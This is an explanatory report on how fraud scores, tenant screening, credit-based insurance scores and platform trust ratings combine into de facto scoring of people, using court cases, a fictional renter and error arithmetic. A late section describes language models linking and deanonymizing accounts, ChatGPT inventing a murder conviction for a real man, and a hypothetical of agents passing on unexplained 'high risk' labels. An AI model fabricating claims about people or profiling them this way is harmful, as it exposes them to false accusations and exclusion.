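# How Separate AI Scores Combine into De Facto Scoring of People

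## What is being scored, and when do separate scores amount to one?

Scoring people means turning records about them into a number, rank or label that guides how others treat them. Lenders have done it for decades. The American firm Fair, Isaac & Co., now FICO, devised a three-digit credit score in 1956 (Citron and Pasquale 2014, *The Scored Society*). Landlords, insurers, shops and online platforms now score people too, often with scores bought from specialist companies. Each score estimates something narrow, such as the chance that a thief is using a card or that a driver will file a claim. But the same person is scored many times, and together the scores can determine where she lives, what she pays and which services she may use, although nobody designed a system to do that. This overall effect is *de facto scoring*.

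The basic method of scoring is old, and Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* explains it using credit. A lender divides past borrowers into those who repaid and those who did not, then weights each trait (credit history, type of job, marital status) by how well it predicts repayment. The lender uses these weights to calculate a score for each new applicant and sets a threshold for approval. Machine learning follows the same logic but can use many more variables, often taken directly from behaviour that phones and computers record. Because developers fit a score to one outcome, a score that predicts loan repayment well may be a poor guide to anything else.

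### Four kinds of score

Fraud scores estimate whether an online action, usually a payment, is dishonest. One maker, Sift (2025), tells consumers that it receives data from thousands of websites and apps. Its clients send email addresses, device details, purchases, messages and, according to Sift's *Service Privacy Notice*, the status of disputed payments. Sift uses this data to score each event from 0 to 100. The client sets the thresholds and can have its system accept the event, block it, ask for a second proof of identity or pass it to an analyst. The payments company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those at 75 or above, according to its guide for merchants, *Transaction risk prevention*. In *Stop fraud without stopping growth*, Stripe estimates a 92% chance that it has already seen the card behind a charge.

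The purpose is easy to defend. Thieves test stolen cards on several sites, so a shop that sees only its own orders detects the fraud too late. Stripe also holds merchants responsible for the payments they accept, including those that customers later dispute.

Sift says that it scores only interactions, not people, and that these scores "do not add up into a single Sift Score about you". That is true of the 0-to-100 number, but Sift also shows its clients how often its network has blocked an identifier such as an email address, which in practice labels the address's owner. In 2019 a New York Times reporter asked Sift for their own file and received more than 400 pages, including years of food orders and every message the reporter had sent to Airbnb hosts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of *I got access to my secret consumer score. Now you can, too*. The file had no overall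 number at the top, but many entries had a percentage rating for fraud or abuse.

Tenant screening scores predict whether an applicant will keep to a lease. *Rental Housing* (2025), by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how screening companies gather an applicant's credit and criminal history, proof of job and income, and records of rent payments or evictions, then sell the landlord a report, in some cases with a score or a recommendation. Landlords have ordinary business reasons to buy these reports, since they want to avoid tenants who cannot pay and to catch false names and forged pay slips.

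The data fit the purpose less well. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) cited industry estimates that the consumer reporting system holds rental payment history for only 1.7% to 2.3% of US renters. A forecast of rent-paying therefore must rely on other conduct, such as repaying loans and cards. The housing magazine Shelterforce (2025) reports that a prospective landlord's management company turned down Mary Louis because her credit score was too low. Months later a lawyer explained that the owners had relied on a score from the screening company SafeRent Solutions. Nobody had asked Louis for proof that she could pay the rent. According to GAO, the plaintiffs in the lawsuit that followed alleged that SafeRent counted credit history and debts unrelated to housing but disregarded housing vouchers, the public subsidy that helped them pay. The court approved a settlement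 in December 2024.

Insurance risk scores, which FICO introduced in the early 1990s, predict claims partly or entirely from a customer's credit history. FICO estimates that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use them in the US states that allow it. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, published by the association of state insurance regulators (NAIC), repeats the estimate. Insurers use the scores to decide whom to cover and at what price, though in most states they may not refuse a customer or raise a premium because of the score alone. Insurers argue that without the scores, careful customers would pay for the claims of riskier ones. In Insurance Journal (2021), TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells such scores, cited a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study that predicted lower premiums with the scores for 59% of consumers and higher ones for 41%. Regulators and consumer advocates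 question whether the scores still track insurance risk after an illness or a lost job, which can damage someone's credit without making a claim more likely.

The makers of these scores tend to say that their customers make the decisions. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which supplies a score called Attract, stresses that it makes no underwriting decisions, and Sift directs people who want to contest a refusal to the business that refused them. That business may not be able to explain the score. GAO heard that landlords, for example, may receive a recommendation without learning which data went into it.

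Platform trust ratings judge whether a user is safe to deal with. Platforms mostly make them for their own use and often don't sell them. As the legal scholars Mac Síthigh and Siems describe in *The Chinese Social Credit System*, buyers and sellers on eBay rate one another in public, and eBay can shut out users with very low ratings. They add that Facebook has confirmed an internal rating of how trustworthy each user is, which it seems to use only to enforce its own rules. According to the US privacy group EPIC, Airbnb's privacy policy discloses that the company scores guests for risk before confirming a booking. Airbnb also owns a patent on estimating a person's "trustworthiness" from sources such as web pages, databases and social network posts. EPIC states that Airbnb uses the patented method, though the patent alone is evidence only that it could. Here too the aim is reasonable, since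 hosts let strangers sleep in their homes.

### Three ways for scores to combine

A *merged score* is one score that a system computes from data or scores drawn from several areas of a person's life. This form most resembles the popular picture of Chinese social credit, in which, as Mac Síthigh and Siems summarise it, one number for a citizen's sincerity and honesty helps to decide whether she gets a loan, a flat or a plane ticket. Genicot notes that the Chinese system is far from fully in place. Merged scores also exist on a smaller scale. Citron and Pasquale cite a 2008 US government complaint about a credit card company that marked customers as riskier for using their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. A tenant score that mixes credit, court and job records is also a merged score, but unlike the score in the popular picture, it is used only for decisions about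 flats.

A *reused score* is a score or flag made for one purpose and then used as an input or criterion in a decision made for another. The most common example is a landlord who refuses applicants below a certain credit score, which was built to predict loan repayment. Credit-based insurance scores are similar, except that the insurer reuses the credit file, including every late payment that lenders reported, rather than the lender's score. Reuse can be hard to spot because nobody needs to compute anything new. Genicot argues that whether a score is "social", and therefore falls under the EU's ban on social scoring, depends on how and in what context someone uses it, so the same score can be lawful in one setting and prohibited in another.

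*Parallel refusals* occur when many separate systems refuse the same person although they share no score. TechEquity (2023), a campaign group, describes a mother of three, "Ms. Jones", whom six apartment complexes turned down. She had a job, a credit score of 629, a housing voucher, and no criminal or adverse rental history. The refusals alone do not establish the cause. The landlords may all have bought one company's score, or different scores built on the same records, or they may have disliked vouchers for other reasons. These are parallel refusals only if the landlords shared no score. Her case is also limited to one market, and it would become de facto scoring if insurers, banks and platforms refused her in the same way.

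Reused scores and parallel refusals look little like the popular picture of scoring people, because neither produces a single overall score that a journalist could publish or a regulator could ask to see.

In 2014, Citron and Pasquale wrote that predictive systems were rating people as borrowers, employees, tenants and customers, and they worried about the credit score's "growing influence as a reputational metric". To show that such numbers can be arbitrary, they cited a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three main credit bureaus. They also repeated the writer Amar Bhidé's warning that nationwide credit scores had replaced the varied judgment of local loan officers, much as planting a single crop in place of many leaves the whole field open to one pest. Researchers now use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers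 rely on the same or similar models. Citron and Pasquale proposed tests by regulators and a right for individuals to challenge bad scores, but these remedies apply to one scorer at a time.

Mac Síthigh and Siems compared China's social credit system with credit ratings, eBay, Uber and Airbnb, asking who designed each system, who uses it, how it scores and who is accountable for it. They concluded that China's system is one instance of a wider phenomenon, which makes the Western systems worth studying for what they might become.

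The legal idea that bears most directly on reuse is *purpose limitation*, a principle of European data protection law. An organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. For example, a clinic that takes a patient's phone number to confirm appointments may send her a reminder but may not sell the number to a lender. The rule is less relevant to parallel refusals, since separate systems can turn someone down without sharing any data. Its effect also depends on how broadly an organisation states its purpose. Sift promises to use consumers' data only for fraud prevention. That purpose still allows it to flag a device on Airbnb because someone used it with a stolen card on Yelp, as its chief executive told the New York Times. Sift's privacy notice also allows clients to use what they receive in their money-laundering checks.

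### A renter with a disputed payment

Well before the current generation of models, disputing a card payment could hurt a shopper's standing with other shops. BadCustomer.com kept a list of people who had done so. HuffPost (2010) reported that it held six million names from the United States and Canada, and that removal cost $99 unless the customer had not knowingly done wrong. Retailers supplied the names without telling the customers, according to Fox Business' *How Charge-Backs can Land Consumers on Blacklist*, and a shop that found a match could refuse the card.

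Irene Walsh is a fictional renter who encounters today's form of de facto scoring. She has a steady job and has never missed a rent payment or made an insurance claim. In March she pays an online furniture shop $480 by card for a desk. The courier leaves it at the wrong address and records it as delivered. Walsh complains to her bank, which reverses the payment (a *chargeback*). The shop checks the courier's record and concludes in good faith that she has the desk and is lying. It reports the payment as fraudulent to its fraud-scoring company and sells the debt to a collector, which reports it to a credit bureau as unpaid.

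In April another shop blocks her order. It uses the same fraud-scoring company, which has scored the order 82 out of 100, above the shop's limit of 75. In May she applies for a flat. The collector's entry has lowered her credit score from 690 to 610, and the landlord's screening company scores her 44 out of 100, below the 50 the landlord requires. The letting agent follows the recommendation without checking the reasons for it and writes that she "did not meet the criteria". Two more landlords, each using a different screening company, also refuse her. In June her car insurer raises her yearly premium from $1,240 to $1,550, in a letter that mentions credit information. In July, with her old lease over, she tries to book a room on a short-stay platform. The platform automatically suspends any account whose email address has a fraud mark from elsewhere in the fraud-scoring network, so it suspends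 hers without giving a reason.

| Company | What it holds about Walsh | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | Order, courier's record, disputed payment | Fraud mark to the fraud scorer; debt to the collector |
| Her bank | Her complaint and the reversed payment | Notice of the reversal to the shop, nothing to the others |
| Fraud scorer | Email address, card, device, activity on all client sites, the fraud mark | Event scores and the fraud mark to client shops and the platform |
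| Debt collector | The $480 debt | An "unpaid" entry to the credit bureau |
| Credit bureau | Loans, cards, repayments, the "unpaid" entry | Credit file and credit score to the screening companies; an insurance score to the insurer |
| Three screening companies | Credit file and score, court records, proof of income | A separate score from each to its own landlord |
| Three landlords | Her application and one screening score each | Nothing |
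| Car insurer | Driving and claims record, insurance score | Nothing |
| Short-stay platform | Bookings, messages, the fraud mark | Account activity to the fraud scorer |

The fraud scorer and the credit bureau exchange no data. Real firms can be more closely connected. Mastercard's *Sellers beware* identifies the fraud-prevention firm Kount as part of Equifax, one of the large credit bureaus, although common ownership does not show that the two share data.

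All three forms occur in her case. Each screening company computes a merged score with limited reach. Her credit score, which was made for lenders, becomes a reused score when it counts against her as a tenant, and the shop's fraud mark becomes one when the platform uses it to judge her as a guest. The three landlords share no tenant score and have no contact with one another, so their decisions are parallel refusals, even though all three rest partly on the same credit bureau file. The fraud mark is a *false positive*, meaning it wrongly flags her as a risk, and the debt is also an error. Her bank is the only company that accepted her account of the desk, and the landlords, the insurer and the platform never hear from it.

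## How does a judgment made for one purpose reach another decision?

Irene Walsh's bank and the furniture shop reached opposite conclusions about the missing desk. Only the shop's conclusion spread, because the shop reported it to a fraud scorer and a debt collector, and both passed it on.

A judgment like the shop's can reach unrelated decisions in several ways. A company can match records from different places to one person, use someone else's score to calculate its own, pool warnings with other companies, or buy data from a broker. Anyone with an AI model can now also ask it to look a person up. These routes often combine. The collector's entry had to be matched to Walsh's file at the credit bureau before it could lower her credit score, and only then could the score count against her as a tenant.

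### Matching records to a person

Record linkage means deciding that records held in different places belong to the same person, and the other routes depend on it. A company starts with details an applicant typed into a form, such as name, address and date of birth. The company, or a credit bureau working for it, compares them with records elsewhere and adds up the matching details.

Agreement on a rare detail is stronger evidence that two records describe the same person than agreement on a common one. Statisticians measure the strength of this evidence with the ratio m/u, where m is the probability that two records agree on a detail if they belong to the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Suppose one adult in 100 has a certain surname, and m is 0.95 because people misspell or change their names. The surname has a ratio of 95. Two strangers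 share a full date of birth about once in 25,000 pairs, so with the same m the date has a ratio of 23,750. Matching software multiplies the two ratios to get more than two million, and accepts the match if that exceeds its threshold.

Whether two million is conclusive depends on the size of the file. Among 250 million adults, 100 strangers will share both the surname and the birth date (250,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/25,000). Adding a first name that one person in 50 has still leaves two. People with common names are therefore more likely to have somebody else's debt or court case end up in their file.

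Some companies have matched records on far less. In 2011 a Nissan dealer in California checked the credit of Sergio Ramirez, who wanted to buy a car. The report from TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, warned that his name matched one on the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. The dealer refused to sell him the car because of this match with a list drawn up for sanctions. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and nobody had checked his date of birth. The class in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, included 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses within about seven months.

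### A score inside another score

Once a company has attached records to a person, it can compute a score, and another company can use that score or the underlying records as input. SafeRent, the screening company whose score led to Mary Louis being denied a flat, worked this way. The most detailed public account is the judge's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* in her lawsuit (Kelley, 2023), which sets out the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them.

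SafeRent scored applicants between 200 and 800 using their credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and evictions, weighting each factor by how well it predicted the applicant's conduct as a tenant. The landlord chose a minimum score in advance, and SafeRent sent back an acceptance, a refusal or a conditional acceptance. Landlords set this minimum without SafeRent telling them the weights or the specific sources of its data, and they could not change the algorithm.

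The plaintiffs objected that the score ignored housing vouchers, even though a public agency pays the voucher's share of the rent straight to the landlord. Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent. On a flat costing $1,500 a month, the agency would pay $1,035 whatever happened to her finances, and only $465 would depend on her. A model that ignores the voucher treats the whole $1,500 as at risk. On average, vouchers pay more than 73% of the rent, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, the case page of Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented her.

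Louis offered references from a landlord and an employer. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. Monica Douglas, the other tenant who sued, had a voucher for about 57% of her rent. Another company refused her because of her score from SafeRent, which had also scored Louis. Douglas appealed with the help of a local housing group, and the company reversed its decision.

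According to Fortune (2024), SafeRent argued that it only supplied scores and reports and that landlords made the decisions. SafeRent and the landlord also argued that federal agencies had clearly accepted credit scores in housing decisions (Law360, *Louis et al v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC et al*). The defence has some force because, according to Kelley's summary of the complaint, applicants with higher SafeRent scores generally do better as tenants. But a score can be right on average and still be wrong about people whose rent mostly comes from someone else.

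In July 2023 Kelley let the housing discrimination claims go ahead and dismissed those under a state consumer protection law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, she held that the federal Fair Housing Act applies to SafeRent. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the score discriminated.

In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, of which up to $1.1 million could go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and to accept limits for five years. With the version of its score for "affordable" housing, it must now send the landlord the underlying information without a score or a recommendation. With its other versions, the landlord gets a score only after certifying that the applicant does not currently use a voucher. SafeRent may score voucher holders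 again only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another body that both sides accept, finds the score valid for them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts can enforce these terms throughout the five years under its *Final Approval Order* (2024), dated 20 November.

The settlement stops SafeRent from blending the credit record into an unvalidated tenant score for voucher holders, but SafeRent may still send the landlord an ordinary credit score made by another company, such as FICO, as long as it identifies the maker. A landlord who refuses everyone with a credit score below 620 could turn down the same people as before.

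Bias in the first score affects who the second decision excludes. According to figures in the complaint, the median credit score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. A cut-off of 620 would therefore exclude more than half of Black consumers and fewer than half of white consumers before the landlord considered anything else. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) uses the term *cascading algorithmic bias* for cases where one system's output becomes an input to others and carries its bias with it. The paper's main example begins with redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Redlining lowered credit scores, which employers, insurers and landlords may all use.

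Chien and colleagues found the pattern in several of the 15 US legal actions they analysed, including Louis's. An investigator has to show both that one algorithm is biased and that the bias persists or grows through the next. They conclude that enforcement agencies lack ways to measure this. They therefore name the problem and document cases of it, but do not estimate how much bias a second system adds.

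Ordinary errors also carry over from one decision to another. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, tested a widely used credit score on the credit files of a million US households from 2004 to 2015. They compared it with a machine learning model they built from the same kind of data, looking at how well each ranked people by their risk of falling 90 days behind on a debt within two years. In one measure of this, the credit score placed a random defaulter below a random non-defaulter about 85% of the time, compared with about 91% for their model.

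The credit score put 41% of consumers in a risk band that did not match their actual chance of default. The share was 26% in the top band but 70% in the "near prime" band, just above subprime. A cut-off of 620 falls in the near prime band, where the score misclassified people most often. The data are more than ten years old and credit scoring has changed since, so the percentages may not hold today. Even so, a landlord who uses a credit score to screen tenants takes on its errors in predicting default, and adds a separate error by treating someone's record of repaying loans as evidence of how they will behave as a tenant.

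A score can also draw on ratings collected by a single company. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery firm Glovo, gave its couriers an "excellence score" based partly on ratings from customers and restaurants. Couriers with high scores could book their working hours first, so a customer's low rating for a late pizza could affect which hours a courier was able to work.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. It found that the company had not properly explained the system to its couriers, had not ensured accurate results, and had no procedure for couriers to get a person to review a decision. The Garante investigated again after press reports that Foodinho had sent a courier a message deactivating his account after he died in a road accident. In November 2024 it fined the company another €5 million, in a case that covered more than 35,000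 couriers. Among other things, it found that the app had passed couriers' location to outside companies even when they were not working. The excellence score determined access to work only at Foodinho, so it was a reused judgment but not de facto scoring across a courier's life.

### Warnings shared among companies

Companies that use the same fraud scorer can affect one another's customers without being in contact. The furniture shop's report helped raise the score the second shop received for Walsh's next order. The platform received a simpler signal, a flag showing that another client had reported her address.

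Everyone involved was preventing fraud, but the consequences grew from a lost order to a lost place to stay.

A client can see that another business reported an address but cannot see the courier's record, Walsh's complaint or the bank's decision to reverse the payment, so it cannot judge whether the report was fair. The mark will disappear only if the shop withdraws its report or the scorer overrules its own client, and the shop still believes that Walsh has the desk. A mark may also follow a device, such as Walsh's tablet if a flatmate uses a stolen card on it.

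These networks must pool reports to work, but the scorer could reduce the harm by giving marks less weight as they age, telling clients when a bank has sided with the customer, or counting a disputed delivery less heavily than a card reported stolen. A client that suspends accounts over any mark ignores these distinctions.

Merchants also buy scores for decisions about service. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that the electronics chain Best Buy had barred a Californian from making returns for a year after he returned three phone cases. Best Buy used a company, The Retail Equation, to track and score returns. In 2019 a campaign group, the Consumer Education Foundation, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate retailers and other businesses that used secret scores to set prices and levels of service. A retailer can use a return score as a reason to treat a customer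 worse even when it does not suspect a crime.

### Data that brokers resell

Data brokers collect data about people from many sources and sell that data or scores based on it. Unlike a fraud network, whose member businesses have all chosen to join, brokers can connect unrelated businesses. The best-documented recent example involves General Motors (GM).

According to the FTC, GM encouraged people who bought its cars to join Smart Driver, part of its OnStar service, and often told them it would help them assess their own driving. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* describes what the agency alleged happened next. From December 2016, GM passed drivers' names, addresses, vehicle numbers, mileage, hard braking and speeds over 80 miles per hour to the broker Verisk. Almost three years later, it began sending similar data, along with time stamps and seat belt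 use, to LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which also sells the Attract insurance score. Both brokers used the vehicle number to match each trip to a person and sold insurers reports that usually covered six months of driving. Many drivers found out only when an insurer cancelled their policy or raised their premium.

Driving data bears on crash risk much more directly than a credit file does, so an insurer has a better case for wanting it. But the vehicle number identifies only the car, so a mother whose son borrows hers can have his driving recorded as her own. A record of hard braking also leaves out why the driver braked, which might have been to avoid a child. And GM had told drivers what the data was for, but the insurer bought the report from a broker.

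GM settled with the FTC, which finalised its order in January 2026. For five years GM may not give drivers' location or driving behaviour to consumer reporting agencies, a US legal category that includes brokers such as these two. For 20 years it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions such as giving a car's location to the emergency services. GM must also let drivers obtain and delete their data.

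Two trade associations, for insurers and for the consumer data industry, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would hurt drivers who want discounts for careful driving and reduce competition. The FTC (2026) replied that the ban was appropriate because GM had misled people about who would use the data, and that drivers could still send their data directly to their own insurers through an app or a device in the car. The insurer learns much the same facts either way, but the original arrangement was wrong because it kept drivers from knowing who would judge them and why, which they do know when they sign up with their insurer.

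The order is weaker on data that has already left GM. The company must delete what it collected without consent and ask the firms that received it to do the same. GM may not share any more data with a firm that does not confirm it received the request, but a broker can remain eligible for more data by confirming receipt without deleting anything. After five years GM may sell to brokers again, with consent.

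The order also binds only GM. US senators Wyden and Markey wrote to the FTC that Honda and Hyundai had shared driving data with Verisk too. Hyundai did so for every customer who switched on the car's internet connection. In October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million in a separate settlement with 36 states (Smalley, *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, 2026). The states put the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million (Law360, *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*). Insurers used the data in part to set rates for many of them, according to the Wisconsin justice department (WisBusiness, *GM to pay $220 million for sharing drivers’ private data*, 2026). Neither settlement establishes how much more any one driver paid.

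### A language model that looks people up

The routes described so far leave a record in somebody's database, which a regulator can demand or the person can ask to see. A general-purpose AI model that can search the web needs no such database. A letting agent could type in Walsh's name, town and employer and ask whether she would make a reliable tenant. The model would run searches, decide which results were about her, and write a paragraph. If the paragraph ended with "possible payment problems", the agent would have a merged score in words instead of a number. The score might exist only in that conversation, and the same question a week later might produce a different answer.

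The model has to link records using ordinary prose. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how well language models can do this, in which they inferred traits such as home location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) linked online accounts belonging to the same person in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their system extracts identifying details from a person's writing, searches a large pool of profiles for similar ones, and has a model reason about the closest candidates. In one test it matched accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their owners' LinkedIn profiles. At its best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none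 at that level of accuracy.

These tests probably overstate the method's accuracy a little. To check the matches, the researchers needed people who had publicly linked their two accounts, and such people may be less careful about what they reveal than people who hide the link. But the researchers started with anonymous accounts, whereas a letting agent starts with a real name and a CV, which should make matching easier. Models have also improved quickly. Even so, at 90% precision, one proposed match in ten is wrong, and someone reading a fluent summary is unlikely to be able to tell which one.

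The model can also get the facts wrong after finding the right person. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT had generated a false answer that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which made it more believable. OpenAI has since let ChatGPT search the web, which makes such inventions less likely, but the model can still find a true story about a different person with the same name.

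So far, experiments and isolated complaints show that models can combine scattered information about a person, but not how often landlords or insurers ask them to. A regulator would struggle to find out, because the user does the combining and nobody has built a system for scoring tenants. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act does not adequately address agents that carry personal data between settings people expect to keep separate, such as work and private life.

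### A scenario in which agents do the scoring

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS describe how judgments might combine without anyone asking for it. They call the result "implicit social scoring". They present it as a possible future scenario, not something they have observed, and do not claim that it will happen.

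In one hypothetical welfare state, AI agents check benefit claims, make payments and look for fraud, and citizens have their own agents to apply for benefits. When a citizen's agent submits a claim, the authority's agent estimates the risk of fraud. By law it can't use ethnicity, but it can use postcode and education, which partly stand in for ethnicity. It labels the citizen "high risk".

Other agencies receive the label without the data or the model behind it, and their agents treat it as a fact about the citizen, like her age. Because these agents have learned from similar data, many of them also rate her as risky, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation. The agencies then check her more often and so find more irregularities, which seem to justify the label. She may respond by applying for less help, and the system may treat the drop in applications as a fall in need and cut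 the budget. People with money can keep their agents away from their other data, but people who depend on housing aid or school grants cannot, because those programmes keep records on them.

Parts of this scenario have real counterparts. The fraud networks described above pass on warnings without the evidence behind them, and Darius and colleagues base much of the scenario on SyRI, a Dutch system that searched combined government records for signs of welfare fraud. The claim that similar models agree, and that their agreement proves little, depends on how much their errors overlap, which can be calculated and measured. The least supported step is that agents come to share unwritten rules about who deserves suspicion. The researchers base this step on studies of artificial agents that learn from one another, mostly in simulations, and no welfare office has yet tested it.

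The scenario also depends on people not intervening. It assumes that the human supervisors who hear appeals have too much work and learn to trust the agents. It is unclear whether they would. Louis's management company told her it could not override the screening, but Douglas's did override it after a housing group helped her ask.

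## What happens to errors when several judgments are combined?

The furniture shop's mistake about Irene Walsh reached another shop, three landlords, an insurer and a booking platform. Those companies also make their own mistakes. The combined harm depends largely on whether the mistakes affect the same people.

Suppose five companies each use a system that wrongly flags 5% of honest people. If the errors are independent, meaning that a flag from one company makes a flag from the next no more likely, an honest person has a 77.4% chance (0.95⁵) of passing all five. The other 22.6% of honest people are wrongly flagged at least once. The chance of being wrongly flagged by all five is 0.05⁵, or about 0.3 in a million.

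Now suppose all five companies buy the same score and use the same cut-off. Anyone wrongly flagged by one company is then wrongly flagged by all five. Of every million honest people, 50,000 get all five flags and 950,000 get none. Each company still wrongly flags 5% of honest people, so testing any one company gives the same result as before.

Mistakes that fall on the same people in several systems are *correlated errors*. The overlap is often partial, but even a little matters. For example, one honest person in 100 might have a mistake, such as a stranger's court case, in a file that all five companies read. If each company flags 80% of these people and about 4.2% of everyone else, its overall rate stays at 5%, but about a third (0.8⁵) of the people with the mistake get all five flags.

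| How the errors overlap | Honest people per million with at least one flag | Honest people per million with all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 226,000 | 0.3 |
| One person in 100 has a mistake in a shared file | 203,000 | 3,300 |
| Fully coinciding | 50,000 | 50,000 |

In the middle case, an honest person flagged by one company has only a 16% chance of being flagged by any other given company. Yet the number of people flagged by all five companies is more than 10,000 times what it would be if the flags were independent.

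Whether scattered or overlapping errors are worse depends on what the person needs. Someone looking for a flat needs only one landlord out of five to accept her, so with scattered errors she loses time and application fees, while fully overlapping errors leave her without a home. If the five companies are a bank, a landlord, an insurer, a shop and a platform, she may need all of them. Scattered errors then affect more people, most of them in only one area of life, while overlapping errors affect fewer people but exclude them from all five services.

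### Five warnings from one record

Overlap also misleads anyone who reads the flags. Suppose 2% of applicants are fraudsters, and a company sees five warnings about one applicant, each three times as likely to appear for a fraudster as for an honest person. Bayes' rule calculates the odds of fraud by multiplying the starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, as matching software does with its ratios. The starting odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by three five times raises them to 243 to 49, a probability of about 83%.

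The multiplication is valid only if the warnings are independent among fraudsters and also among honest people. If all five warnings repeat a single record, the other four add no evidence. The odds should then triple only once, to 3 to 49, which makes the probability of fraud about 6%. If the warnings come from two separate records, the probability is about 16%.

Suppose five systems each flag 15% of fraudsters and 5% of honest people, and that 20,000 of a million applicants are fraudsters. If the systems are independent, all five would flag an average of 1.5 fraudsters and 0.3 honest people. If they are copies of one system, all five would flag 3,000 fraudsters and 49,000 honest people. A company with records on many applicants could therefore detect copying, because five flags would appear far more often than expected, but a landlord with a dozen applicants would have too few cases to tell.

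Five warnings that really come from separate sources are a good reason for suspicion. But the reader has to know where each one came from, and the flags that companies pass on often omit that.

Tenant screening reports have listed the same eviction case more than once. The FTC and the CFPB alleged that TransUnion's screening subsidiary, which obtained eviction records from LexisNexis, had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. According to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, the subsidiary often reported successive developments in one eviction proceeding as separate evictions until April 2021. TransUnion and the subsidiary agreed to pay $23 million in total to settle these and other charges.

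Criminal records can also count one offence several times. According to NCLC's *Two New CFPB Advisory Opinions Facilitate Private FCRA Litigation*, an arrest, a charge, a conviction and a release can look like four offences. Duplicates can also arise when a screening company gets its data from several sources. A CFPB opinion in the Federal Register (2024) warned that such repetition makes a person's history seem longer than it is, and cited a study in which one background report listed 50 charges for somebody with two drug convictions, though the 50 may include other people's charges as well as duplicates.

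The agents in the Fraunhofer welfare scenario double-count in the same way when they read one another's "high risk" labels.

### Fair deciders can be unfair together

So far, this section has assumed that each system makes the same share of mistakes about everybody. Companies and regulators also test whether a system treats comparable people alike. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that systems that each pass such a test can be unfair when combined.

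They mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which starts from a measure of how different two people are for a given purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1. Decisions are fair if the gap between any two people's chances of acceptance is no larger than their measured difference. Two equally qualified students must have equal chances, and two students who differ by 0.1 may have chances up to ten percentage points apart.

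Suppose two students have qualifications of 0.5 and 0.01, and each college admits a student with probability equal to that student's qualification. The students' chances differ by 0.49, the same as their qualifications, so each college is fair. But students care about getting into at least one college. If two colleges decide independently, the stronger student's chance of that is 1 − 0.5², or 75%, and the weaker student's is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The gap has grown from 49 points to 73, more than the 49 the definition allows, although neither college has changed how it admits students.

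In general, if the two chances are p and q, the gap after two colleges is (p − q)(2 − p − q), which exceeds the original gap whenever p and q add up to less than 1. The gap eventually shrinks, because anyone with some chance at each college will get in somewhere if she applies to enough. In this example, it peaks at about 93 points with six colleges and falls back below its original 49 only after about 70. Dwork and Ilvento also show that the problem does not arise if everyone has at least a 50% chance with each decider. It is therefore worst for people with poor chances everywhere, who are also the most likely to need several attempts.

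Another gap arises when people can make different numbers of attempts. If two renters each have a 50% chance with any landlord, but one can afford one application fee and the other can afford two, their chances of finding a flat are 50% and 75%.

Combined decisions can also be unfair when a person needs several approvals. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten equally qualified students whom a university has admitted. Two can pay the fees, five need help with a quarter of the fees and three need full support. The financial aid office, which is short of money, gives every student the same chance of full support. The two who can pay will attend regardless, while the other eight can attend only if they receive support. Admissions and financial aid have each treated the ten alike by their own standards, but the students still have different chances of attending.

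The proof rests on two assumptions that real scores often violate. The first is that someone can supply a measure of how different two people are. Dwork and Ilvento call the need for this measure the main practical barrier to using the definition, and there is no agreed measure of how alike two prospective tenants are. The second is that each decider makes a separate random choice. A landlord with a cut-off of 620 will refuse an applicant who scores 610 every time, and so will the next landlord who uses the same score and cut-off. If the two colleges shared a single random draw, the students' chances would stay at 50% and 1%, so the gap would not widen, but the second application would help neither student.

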